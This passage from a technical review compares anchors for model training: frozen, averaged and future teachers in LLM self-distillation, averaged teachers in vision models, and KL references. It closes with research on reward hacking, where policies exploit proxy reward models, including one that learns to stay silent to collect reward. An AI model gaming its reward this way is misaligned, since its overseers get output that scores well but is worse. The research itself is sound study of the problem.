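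Two choices by Zhao and colleagues probably helped. They capped how much any one vocabulary entry could add to the loss, because the teacher and policy had differed more on style words than on mathematical terms. They also used Qwen3's long-reasoning mode for the teacher but not for the policy, so the teacher encouraged longer responses at first. When Kim and colleagues trained the smallest model this way, its early gains faded as training continued.

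Anyone reproducing these methods should check which weights the teacher uses. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* describes the teacher and policy as one model with shared weights in its algorithm, but uses a frozen copy of the initial model as the teacher in its experiments.

### A teacher from later in training

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Train Ahead, Distill Back*, tested a teacher that had been trained for longer than the policy. They trained the model by self-distillation for 50 updates, saved the result as a future teacher, and restarted training from the initial weights. For the first 25 updates of the new run, the future teacher supervised the policy on problems that it had solved correctly, with its own solution in the prompt. The initial model was the teacher for all other problems and for the rest of the run.

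The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-4B on three mathematics competitions.

| Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 20.0 | 19.2 | 10.8 | 16.7 |
| Current weights | 29.2 | 29.2 | 16.9 | 25.1 |
| Moving average | 32.5 | 28.6 | 16.4 | 25.8 |
| Frozen initial model | 33.3 | 28.3 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Future teacher, built with a frozen teacher | 50.6 | 44.2 | 29.2 | 41.3 |
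| Future teacher, built with an averaged teacher | 66.7 | 55.8 | 35.0 | 52.5 |

The frozen teacher beat the moving-average teacher by only about 1.5 of the 90 problems, which is too small a lead to mean much. Most of the lead came from HMMT, and the moving average did better on AIME 2025. Using the current weights as the teacher did not cause a collapse here. That teacher probably changed slowly, because the learning rate was low, the program trained only small added matrices instead of all the weights, and it clipped gradients tightly.

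The gains from future teachers are much larger and depend on both the teacher and the solutions in its prompt. Using the future teacher gave 34.1% with the policy's own correct solutions and 41.3% with the future model's solutions. Using the initial model as teacher gave a lower score with the future model's solutions (23.3%) than with the policy's (27.5%). Timing also mattered: using the future teacher only in updates 25 to 50 gave 30.2%.

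In a test with Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the restarted policy reached a higher peak than one trained without interruption for the same total number of updates, so the extra updates do not explain the whole gain. The update count does not include the compute used to generate the future model's solutions.

Returning the policy to its initial weights undoes the drift from the first 50 updates, but learning from the future teacher can bring back the effects of those updates. These may include bad habits as well as better reasoning, so a restart does not protect against drift.

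### Testing explanations for the disagreement

The table covers only teachers that are no newer than the policy. The update rate in the table is the fraction of the new average that comes from the current weights at each update.

| Study | Task | Extra information | Update rate | Run length | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | Programming, 131 problems | Error messages and the policy's correct solutions | 0.01 | 90 steps | Blend or average, by about 1 point on average accuracy |
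| Shenfeld and colleagues | New skills and facts | Expert demonstrations | 0.01–0.05 | 1–4 passes over the data | Average |
| Kim and colleagues | Mathematics, 14,000 problems | Full solutions | 0.05 | About 100 steps | Frozen |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mathematics, 29,434 problems | The policy's correct solutions | Not stated | At least 75 steps | Frozen, by 1.7 points |

Frozen teachers gave better results in both mathematics comparisons, while moving teachers did better in the two comparisons on other subjects. The variety of problems may matter more than the subject. In the programming runs, each problem came up about 22 times, and the final test used the same problems with additional hidden checks. In Kim and colleagues' runs, each problem came up fewer than two times on average, and the tests used new problems. When a policy stops checking its work, its performance suffers less on problems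 it has practised many times.

Kim and colleagues varied the number of training problems, and their results fit this account. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter, but with 512 problems its training score fell behind GRPO's. These runs all used a frozen teacher, so they show when self-distillation works, but the link to the choice of teacher is an inference.

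The content of the extra information, and not only how much it helps, explains part of the disagreement. In Shenfeld and colleagues' work, expert demonstrations brought the tool-use teacher to 100% accuracy, yet a moving average worked well. They also trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical demonstrations that contained no reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, while its responses shortened only from 4,612 to 4,180 tokens. This agrees with the prompt test in mathematics, where a solution without its reasoning left most expressions of doubt in place. The greater danger seems to come from a complete line of reasoning that the model can simply follow.

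The starting model matters for a similar reason. Hübotter and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode off. The model expresses far less doubt in this setting, so it had less of this behaviour to lose.

A developer can check for this problem before training by sampling responses from the initial model with and without the extra information, then comparing their accuracy, length, expressed doubt, refusals and formatting. A moving teacher may amplify any difference between the two sets. If the extra information changes little besides accuracy, a moving teacher is a safer choice.

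The update rate is another possible cause. If both training programs updated the average once per step, the initial model still made up 37% of the teacher after 100 steps in the programming comparison, where the rate was 0.01, but only 0.6% in the mathematics comparison, where it was 0.05. Differences in learning rate probably matter less. The learning rate was ten times as high in mathematics, but the programming runs appear to have made 32 model updates per step, compared with two or four in mathematics.

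A high update rate does not always cause harm. Hübotter and colleagues used 0.05 for science questions and tool use, and SDPO beat GRPO in most of those tests. Testing an averaged teacher with a rate of 0.01 on the mathematics problems of Kim and colleagues would help separate the effect of the rate from that of the task. The studies also used different loss functions, which can greatly affect accuracy. For Zhao and colleagues' smallest model, AIME 2025 accuracy after 50 steps was 43.9% with the forward KL and 37.5% with the reverse KL.

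The programming and mathematics runs lasted about the same number of steps, so run length cannot explain the main disagreement. However, it limits how far the results apply. Over thousands of steps, a frozen teacher would fall further behind a policy that keeps improving, and a moving teacher would have more time to amplify unwanted changes. Even at a rate of 0.01, an average updated at every step would move almost as far as the policy over a 10,000-step run.

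For a short run with full solutions in the teacher's prompt, a frozen teacher is the better default. For a long run, a developer could start with a frozen teacher and replace it only after the policy has passed tests on new problems and on behaviour outside the task. None of these experiments tested that schedule, so the developer would need to compare it with a run in which the teacher stays frozen throughout.

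## Averaged teachers over very long runs in vision

Most experiments comparing teachers for language models lasted about a hundred steps. Image models have trained against averaged copies of themselves for up to a million steps, and some have kept adapting through millions of changing images, which is long enough for slow drift to become visible.

### How BYOL learns from its own average

BYOL learns to describe images without labels. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, train an online network by gradient steps and keep an exponential moving average of its weights as a target network. Each step has four parts:

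1. The training program makes two altered versions of an image, for example by cropping it differently and changing its colours.
2. The target network turns one version into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it.
3. The online network processes the other version, and a small added network, the predictor, tries to predict the target's vector. A gradient step reduces the error.
4. The target network's average takes in the new online weights.

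Training could collapse if both networks gave every image the same vector, because the predictions would then be perfect but the features would be useless. Grill and colleagues borrowed the slow-moving target from reinforcement learning, where target networks stabilize Q-learning.

They tested five decay values on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Each run made 300 passes over the data, or about 94,000 updates. They then measured how well a simple classifier could recognize the categories from the learned features.

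| Decay of the target | Average age early in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (never updated) | Always the random starting network | 18.8% |
| 0.999 | 999 steps | 69.8% |
| 0.99 | 99 steps | 72.5% |
| 0.9 | 9 steps | 68.4% |
| 0 (copied at every step) | 0 steps | 0.3% |

In the three successful runs, the decay rose gradually towards 1, so the target followed the online network closely at first and was almost frozen by the end.

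The never-updated target is a random network whose own features give only 1.4% accuracy. Its poor result is therefore not evidence about anchoring to a good initial model, but it shows that a network can learn far better features than its frozen teacher has.

Whether training collapses at a decay of 0 depends on other parts of the design. Grill and colleagues suggest that the average helps mainly by changing slowly enough for the predictor to keep up. When they removed the average but raised the predictor's learning rate, accuracy reached 66.5%. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also describes training without an average, after adjusting the penalties that prevent collapse.

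An averaged teacher can also work well at first and fail later. In *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026), models that predicted only the final layer of an averaged teacher began to lose accuracy after 200 passes over the data. Predicting several of the teacher's layers prevented the decline, but the method still collapsed without averaging.

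### How DINOv3's image features decayed

The longest of these runs improved at classification but got worse at segmentation, which labels every part of an image. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a 6.7-billion-parameter image model for a million steps of 4,096 images each. Like BYOL, the model learned by matching an averaged copy of itself. It produces one feature vector for the whole image, which classification uses, and one for each 16-by-16-pixel patch, which segmentation needs.

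Classification accuracy rose throughout training, but segmentation scores began to fall after about 200,000 steps and ended below their early level. At 200,000 steps, a patch's vector resembled those of related patches nearby, but by 600,000 steps it also resembled those of many unrelated patches. Meanwhile, the patch vectors had become more similar to the vector for the whole image and lost information about their own location.

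The averaged teacher could not prevent this because it declined along with the model. Even with a decay of 0.9999, the checkpoints it averages are only about 10,000 steps old on average, or 1% of the run.

### Tying the model to an earlier checkpoint

Siméoni and colleagues repaired the features with a method they call Gram anchoring. For each image, they compute the similarity between every pair of patches, both in the current model and in an earlier checkpoint. The added loss is

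Σ (s_ij − a_ij)²,

where s_ij is the current model's similarity between patches i and j, and a_ij is the earlier checkpoint's. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 patches, which gives 65,536 entries in the sum.

If the checkpoint gives a patch of a dog and a patch of grass a similarity of 0.1, and later training raises it to 0.6, that entry adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the loss. If training instead rotates all the patch vectors together, their similarities stay the same and the loss is zero. The model can therefore keep changing its features as long as it preserves the similarities between patches.

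The schedule had three stages:

1. Train for a million steps without the added loss.
2. Add the loss, with an early checkpoint as the anchor.
3. Every 10,000 steps, replace the anchor with the current averaged teacher.

Segmentation improved greatly within the first 10,000 steps of the repair. The next table compares anchors by their scores on segmentation (ADE20k), depth estimation and ImageNet. Some anchors received images at double the usual resolution, which gives smoother patch features.

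| Anchor | Resolution for the anchor | Segmentation score | Depth error (lower is better) | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.3 | 0.307 | 88.2% |
| Step 200,000 | Normal | 53.6 | 0.285 | 88.0% |
| Step 200,000 | Double | 55.7 | 0.281 | 88.0% |
| Step 100,000 | Double | 55.7 | 0.284 | 87.9% |

An anchor from step 1,000,000 did harm because its own patch features had already decayed. A good anchor therefore had to come from before that decay, but its exact age mattered little. Classification accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points.

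Stage 3 is a form of reference reset. It probably did no harm because the first 10,000 steps with the old anchor had already repaired much of the damage, so the new anchor was a copy of a better model. Segmentation on ADE20k improved further after the anchor replacements.

Siméoni and colleagues also trained smaller models for a million steps with the finished large model as a fixed teacher, and saw no such decay. This is consistent with the moving teacher being part of the cause, but the students had at most 0.8 billion parameters, and the decay mainly affects large models.

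Later work has reused the method and found limits to it. *HERO* (2026) trains a model for microscope images of tissue and, for 20,000 further steps, anchors it to a frozen checkpoint from step 200,000. In *CODI* (2026), Gram anchoring restored the patch features of a small model, but fine-tuning with a different training loss scored 1.2 points higher on segmentation. Training from scratch with that loss, which prevented the decay rather than repairing it, scored 2.9 points higher than Gram anchoring.

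*The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested what the anchor preserves. With a checkpoint from an older method as the anchor, a medium-sized model became much better at matching the same point across different pictures, with mixed effects on how well its features recorded appearance. In a larger model, the deeper layers recorded appearance better, but matching did not improve consistently. The loss compares patches only within one image, so it can leave other properties unprotected.

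### Classifiers that keep adapting after deployment

A deployed classifier may encounter fog, blur or sensor noise that its training images did not contain. In continual test-time adaptation, the model keeps training on the unlabeled images it receives. Tent, a widely used method, trains the model to be more confident in its own predictions, but a model could satisfy this objective perfectly by confidently giving every image the same label.

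Three methods use the original weights to prevent this kind of failure.

**CoTTA** combines an averaged teacher with random restoration. The teacher labels each image, and if the original model has low confidence on it, the teacher averages its predictions over many altered versions. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions. After each update, every weight has a small chance of returning to its original value. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) sets this chance at 1%, so each weight is restored about once every 100 steps on average.

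On small corrupted images, the error rate was 20.7% with Tent and 18.3% with the averaged teacher. Averaging over altered images lowered it to 17.4%, but accuracy still deteriorated over time. Adding restoration lowered the error to 16.2%. In a longer test, a model went through driving scenes in fog, night, rain and snow ten times, seeing 16,000 images in total. Its segmentation score in fog was 70.9 in the first round and 70.8 in the last, while Tent's fell from 69.0 to 61.8.

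**EATA** uses a penalty tied to the original weights. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, define it as

β · Σ ω_i · (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²,

where θ_i is a weight's current value, θ_i⁰ is its original value, and ω_i estimates how much the original model's predictions depend on it. Before adaptation starts, they calculate ω_i from about 2,000 ordinary images. The penalty is therefore a rough version of the Fisher approximation to the KL divergence from the original model, measured on ordinary images. Unlike the usual KL penalty on training prompts, it protects behaviour on inputs that are absent from the current stream.

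EATA also skips images that the model is very unsure about and images that resemble earlier ones. Niu and colleagues adapted a model to 15 kinds of corruption in sequence without resetting it. With EATA, the model's accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to its original level, whereas with Tent it fell towards zero after the first three kinds, or roughly 2,300 updates.

**RDumb** resets all the weights to their original values every 1,000 steps. Between resets, it uses EATA's training objective without the penalty. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) proposed it as a simple baseline for judging more elaborate methods.

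### Which methods collapsed, and when

Press and colleagues define collapse as accuracy falling below the original, unadapted model's. Their benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), blends one kind of corruption smoothly into the next. Each run contains 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 updates, ten times as many as the usual test. The table gives average accuracy over whole runs for ResNet-50, a standard image network. ETA is EATA without its penalty.

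| Method | Use of the original weights | Usual test | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | None | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | Random restoration | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | None | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | Penalty | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | Full reset | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

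Tent collapsed in the usual test of 750,000 images. CoTTA was declining there but still ahead of the unadapted model, and ETA showed no sign of decline. Both collapsed on the longer benchmark, as did three other methods that Press and colleagues tested.

CoTTA may have been at a disadvantage, because Press and colleagues describe a restoration rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate Wang and colleagues report. At 0.1%, about 1,000 steps would pass between restorations.

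EATA was the only earlier method to avoid collapse with ResNet-50, but it failed with a vision transformer. On the medium benchmark it scored 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation, and a stronger penalty did not help. RDumb, which uses full resets, scored 50.2%. But with another transformer on the hard benchmark, RDumb also did worse than the unadapted model, scoring 8.0% compared with 9.3%.

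Full resets work well here because the model relearns quickly. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 steps, and its accuracy then fell more slowly than it had risen. In a separate test of reset intervals, resetting too often discarded too much learning. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, compared with 46.7% every 1,000 steps and 46.4% every 2,000.

### Frozen and averaged teachers compared directly

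In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) compared an averaged teacher with a frozen one and changed nothing else. They took the basic training losses from CoTTA and another method, AdaContrast, and removed all other safeguards. The averaged teacher had a decay of 0.999, and the frozen teacher kept its original weights.

| Training loss | Teacher | Corruption sequence, once | Same sequence, 20 times | CCC |
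|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no adaptation) | – | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| CoTTA's | Averaged | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| CoTTA's | Frozen | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| AdaContrast's | Averaged | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| AdaContrast's | Frozen | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

After one pass through the sequence, the choice of teacher made little difference. With the averaged teacher, accuracy began to fall after the second or third pass. Sójka and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop like the one in self-distillation, except that it amplifies wrong labels rather than the loss of uncertainty. The mistakes a frozen teacher makes do not grow in this way.

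They then froze the teachers in four complete methods and tested each on five long benchmarks with two batch sizes. Accuracy was at least a point below the unadapted model's in 21 of 40 cases with averaged teachers, compared with three with frozen teachers.

A frozen teacher can also limit a model's performance. On 20 repetitions of the corruption sequence, the complete CoTTA method reached 52.8% with its averaged teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one. But the averaged version was much more sensitive to the learning rate. At ten times the learning rate, it fell to 4.1%, while the frozen version reached 25.7%.

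Run length can also change whether an averaged or a frozen teacher does better. With CoTTA and a decay of 0.9999, the averaged teacher beat the frozen one over 20 repetitions but was far behind it after 100. A developer who chose the decay using the shorter test would have picked the wrong anchor for the longer run.

Moving teachers did do better than frozen ones in short runs elsewhere in vision. *PE-OPSD* (2026), which trained an image generator for 500 steps, found that a frozen teacher did as well as an averaged one at first but reached a lower peak. A decay of 0.999 worked best, while 0.9 produced visible flaws in the images. In *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (2026), a detector scored 47.4% when its teacher changed once per pass through the data, 46.2% with a frozen teacher and 45.8% when the teacher changed twice per pass.

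### What carries over to language models

The vision systems get their training targets from the model itself, with no external reward, so the teacher's mistakes become mistakes in the targets. In reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers, a wrong answer still gets no reward after the reference model has drifted. The collapse of averaged teachers in vision is therefore weak evidence that an averaged reference would make this kind of training collapse.

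On-policy self-distillation is much closer to the vision systems, because its teacher also supplies the targets. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), a language model learned to apply its safety training in more languages. A frozen teacher gave the best balance of safety and general ability, while an averaged teacher with an update rate of 0.05 caused both to collapse.

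DINOv3's classification accuracy kept rising while its patch features decayed. Similarly, even with a reliable reward, a language model's mathematics scores could rise while its writing or refusals deteriorated. If tests show that an earlier checkpoint still has the lost abilities, that checkpoint may be the best anchor, even if it comes from partway through the run.

Gram anchoring also suggests applying the penalty only to what needs protection, much as the multi-agent training method imitates the initial model on general prompts. No comparable measure of relations between features is established in language-model fine-tuning.

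RDumb's full resets carry over least well to language models. An image classifier can readapt in about 200 steps, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero took thousands of steps to learn to reason. Partial restoration would discard less, and *CTTA-T* (2025) adapts CoTTA's form of it to text classifiers. It restores randomly chosen weights only in the teacher, so that restoration does not disrupt the student, which produces the answers.

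## Which anchor limits reward hacking

A reward model is most accurate on responses like those in its training data, which in RLHF usually come from the initial model. As the policy drifts from that model, it writes responses unlike any that people have compared. For example, if the longer answer was usually the better one in the training data, the reward model may give its highest scores to rambling answers longer than any in that data. An anchor at the initial model should therefore keep the policy's responses similar to those the reward model can score accurately, while an anchor that follows the policy should let them drift away. Experiments support the first prediction better than the second.

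### How true quality changes with drift

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these labels. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, without a KL penalty, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

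The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The gold score closely followed the formula

gold score = d · (a − b · ln d), where d = √KL(π‖π₀).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Quality peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. If a is three times b, the peak is at about 55 nats, and by about 403 nats the policy has lost all its gains and is back at the initial model's score of zero. The second distance is about 7.4 times the first, whatever the constants. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the policy could drift further before quality fell. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller one.

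Gao and colleagues then added KL penalties of several strengths, with the initial model as the reference. With a stronger penalty, the policy stopped closer to the initial model, but at any given distance from that model the gold score was the same as without a penalty. The proxy score was higher, so the gap between apparent and real quality grew. In their runs the penalty had no benefit over stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

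They also noticed that keeping the policy close to a recent snapshot, as PPO does, slowed its drift from the initial model and seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty. They could not explain this, but it was an early hint that a recent anchor can limit over-optimization as well as stabilize updates.

The same curve appears in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The curve had half the fitting error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Penalizing length changed the trade-off between quality and drift but did not prevent quality from declining.

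Some later comparisons found a larger benefit from the penalty. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with several methods and used GPT-4 to compare each with their own method, EPPO. On helpfulness prompts, EPPO won 72% of comparisons with the supervised fine-tuned model, 76% with plain PPO and 59% with PPO plus a KL penalty. By this indirect comparison, plain PPO left the model slightly worse than before reinforcement learning, while PPO with the penalty made it clearly better. On summarization, plain PPO improved the model, and adding the penalty improved it further. These comparisons used finished models, so stopping plain PPO earlier might have achieved part of the same gain.

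EPPO also anchors the policy to the supervised fine-tuned model, but it compares only one number, the energy loss. This is the sum of the absolute values entering the network's final layer minus the sum of those leaving it. EPPO subtracts from the reward in proportion to the difference between the policy's energy loss and the fine-tuned model's. Miao and colleagues chose this measure because responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking had unusually high energy loss. The policy can change its wording freely as long as its energy loss stays close to the fine-tuned model's.

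### Moving the anchor together with the reward model

If developers collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model, the region where the reward is accurate moves too. Gao and colleagues worked out what this might gain. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. Their formula becomes

gold score = d · (a − b · ln d + b · ln k).

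With four rounds, the peak is four times as high and comes at four times the distance, or 16 times the KL divergence. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances of successive rounds add up, and it was not tested in training. It still gives a reason to reset the reference when switching to a new reward model. The new comparisons came from the recent policy, so staying close to that policy keeps the new reward accurate. This reason does not apply to a reset that keeps the old reward model.

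### Rewards with extreme errors

A KL penalty can fail even when the reference is the initial model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied rewards that are the sum of true quality and an error, and showed that the outcome depends on how often the error is extreme. If the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, some policy achieves arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the initial model.

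A model can raise its average reward by producing a tiny number of responses with enormous rewards. Suppose training raises the share of responses scoring above t to 10/t. These responses contribute at least 10 to the average reward. The table gives the KL divergence this requires from two initial models. The initial share of responses scoring above t is 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−t) in the light-tailed case.

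| Score t | Share above t after training | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the last row of the heavy-tailed case, 99.9% of responses are as good as before, and the average reward has risen by about 10 or more, but almost all of that rise is error. A penalty of 0.01 nats is little warning of this. In the light-tailed case, the same strategy incurs a penalty of about 10 nats. The smallest penalty for raising the average reward by 10 is still about 7.6 nats, achieved by shifting probability gradually towards higher scores.

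Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and quality has no upper bound. They acknowledge that errors in practice probably are related to quality, as when a reward model overrates long responses.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. For responses from a Llama chat model, the scores looked roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. A search for high-scoring nonsense found token sequences so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Extreme errors therefore don't seem to be the main problem with reward models like these. A developer can rule them out by capping the reward, and a checker that gives only 0 or 1 is already capped.

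The argument doesn't require the reference to be the initial model, so a recent checkpoint has the same weakness. The weakness may be worse in a recent checkpoint, because any extreme responses the policy had learned by then are more likely under it than under the initial model.

### References that make bad behaviour cheap

The reference model itself can allow reward hacking. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a pretrained model only predicts what people would write. Its predictions are uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to actions that no person would take, and reinforcement learning can then amplify them.

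A policy can stay close to an initial model trained to imitate people and still behave unlike them. Suppose people never do a certain thing, but the initial model does it 0.5% of the time because it is uncertain. A policy that matches the initial model has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from people. If the policy instead always does something that the initial model does with probability p, its KL divergence from the initial model is ln(1/p) nats, which is about 10 nats when p is 1 in 22,000.

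Cohen and colleagues proved a stronger result for an idealized predictor that considers every possible computer program and favors short ones. After any unprecedented event, a policy can earn close to the maximum reward with a KL divergence from the predictor that depends on how simple the reward and the event are to describe. More training data helps very little, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. Real language models only loosely resemble this predictor, so the researchers tested the idea on a real model.

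In one experiment, the open model Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and a policy trained with Mixtral as the reference played the teacher. The policy earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Training capped the total KL divergence of each 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats instead of using a penalty. With a fixed penalty coefficient, the reward outweighed the penalty as soon as the policy found a good strategy, and a coefficient large enough to prevent that kept the policy from learning anything.

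When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from Mixtral, the policy playing the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which was safer than risking a sad reply. The first few silences used most of the 20 nats. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the policy did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the untrained Mixtral better than the 10-nat policy 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat policy 89% of the time.

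In longer conversations with the same total divergence allowance, the average divergence per token fell, but silence was as common as before in the 10-nat policy and more common in the 20-nat one. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence of a response. A penalty averaged over tokens would barely increase with a switch to silence, because 10 nats spread over a 10,000-token response is 0.001 nats per token.

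Anchoring to a recent checkpoint penalizes the switch even less. If the behaviour has spread from 1 in 22,000 responses to 1 in 100 by the time the reference is reset, the KL divergence required to adopt it completely falls from 10 nats to 4.6.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, built from all the predictors of a trusted person's actions that remain plausible given the data. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these predictors assigns. If one of them gives an action zero probability, so does the reference, and a policy with any finite limit on KL divergence from the reference can never take that action. Where the predictors disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system uses the remainder to ask a person for help. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this reference constrains a policy at least as tightly as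 the trusted person's own policy would, but nobody knows how to compute it for a real language model.

### Resets in summarization

These arguments suggest that an anchor should stay at the initial model or be even stricter. However, in the most direct experiment on reference resets and reward hacking, most of the summarization tests gave evidence against this.

Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained a proxy on 278,496 pairs that the gold model had labelled. They made only one update on each batch, so clipping had no effect and the reference model was the only anchor. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to one written by a person.

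| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference model beat keeping it fixed by 8 to 16 points in three settings and made no real difference in the fourth. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one with a fixed reference. The same idea had little effect on DPO, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.8.

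For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues tried six coefficients from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and five from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. When they plotted the gold score against the KL divergence from the initial model, resets did better than the fixed reference at any of the coefficients tried, so a badly chosen coefficient does not explain the gap.

### Flat optima and accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues explain the result through the shape of the reward around the policy. At a sharp optimum, a small change in the model's weights lowers the reward a lot, while at a flat one it hardly matters. They argue in three steps that flat optima are safer:

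1. Near a flat optimum, small changes to a response also have little effect on its proxy reward.
2. True quality should be nearly equal for two responses that are nearly the same.
3. If the proxy scores two such responses very differently, it must therefore be wrong about at least one of them.

The third step yields a lower bound on the reward model's error. Let δ be the largest distance at which two responses count as similar, and suppose their true rewards then differ by at most Lδ. If the proxy scores differ by more than K for a share P of sampled pairs, and K is larger than Lδ, then

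excess loss ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P.

The excess loss measures how much worse the proxy predicts preferences than the true reward would, and σ is the logistic function. If Lδ is 0.1, K is 2 and a tenth of pairs behave this way, the excess loss is at least 0.025. For comparison, assigning each option a 50% chance of being preferred gives a total loss of 0.69.

They then checked whether resets lead to flatter optima. At intervals during training, they applied 32 random changes to the weights and recorded the largest drop in reward. Right after each reset, the gradient became large and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the optimum became flatter. The reward model's predictions on the policy's own responses also became more accurate, so the next period began from a policy on which the reward model worked better.

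In this account, the gradient shrinks mainly after the reward has stopped rising, so a developer who resets as soon as progress stalls, as NVIDIA did, may lose most of the benefit. In summarization runs of 1,500 steps, longer periods between resets generally gave a better trade-off between gold score and drift, but Ackermann and colleagues settled on 200 steps because longer periods took too much computation.

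The theory assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete. It also doesn't cover flat errors, such as when a reward model overrates every long answer by about the same amount. This kind of error creates no sharp peak in the reward, so a policy can settle on long answers with a small gradient.

### Penalizing the gradient directly

If flatness is what helps, a developer can aim for it without any reference model. Ackermann and colleagues do this by computing two gradients on the same batch. The first, g₁, is the gradient at the current weights, and the second, g₂, is the gradient after moving the weights slightly, by ε · g₁. The update then uses

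g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/ε,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. In a flat region the two gradients are almost equal and the second term vanishes. Where the gradient changes quickly, that term steers training towards flatter ground.

They compared this with both kinds of reference on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the final responses against reference answers. They stopped each run early based on its win rate during training.

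| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty, no reference | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Here the fixed reference beat both resets and no penalty at the two larger sizes. Resets won only at the smallest, by half a point. Every run without a penalty also used early stopping, so the fixed reference did more than make training stop sooner. Gao et al. (2022) had found that it did no more than that.

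The best method in this table has no anchor. It was not clearly the best in summarization. Its highest score there, in a set of small tests on Pythia 1B, was 58.4%, lower than the scores with either kind of reference in the main comparison. Those tests used one run per setting and may have differed from the main comparison in other ways, so they don't settle the ranking.

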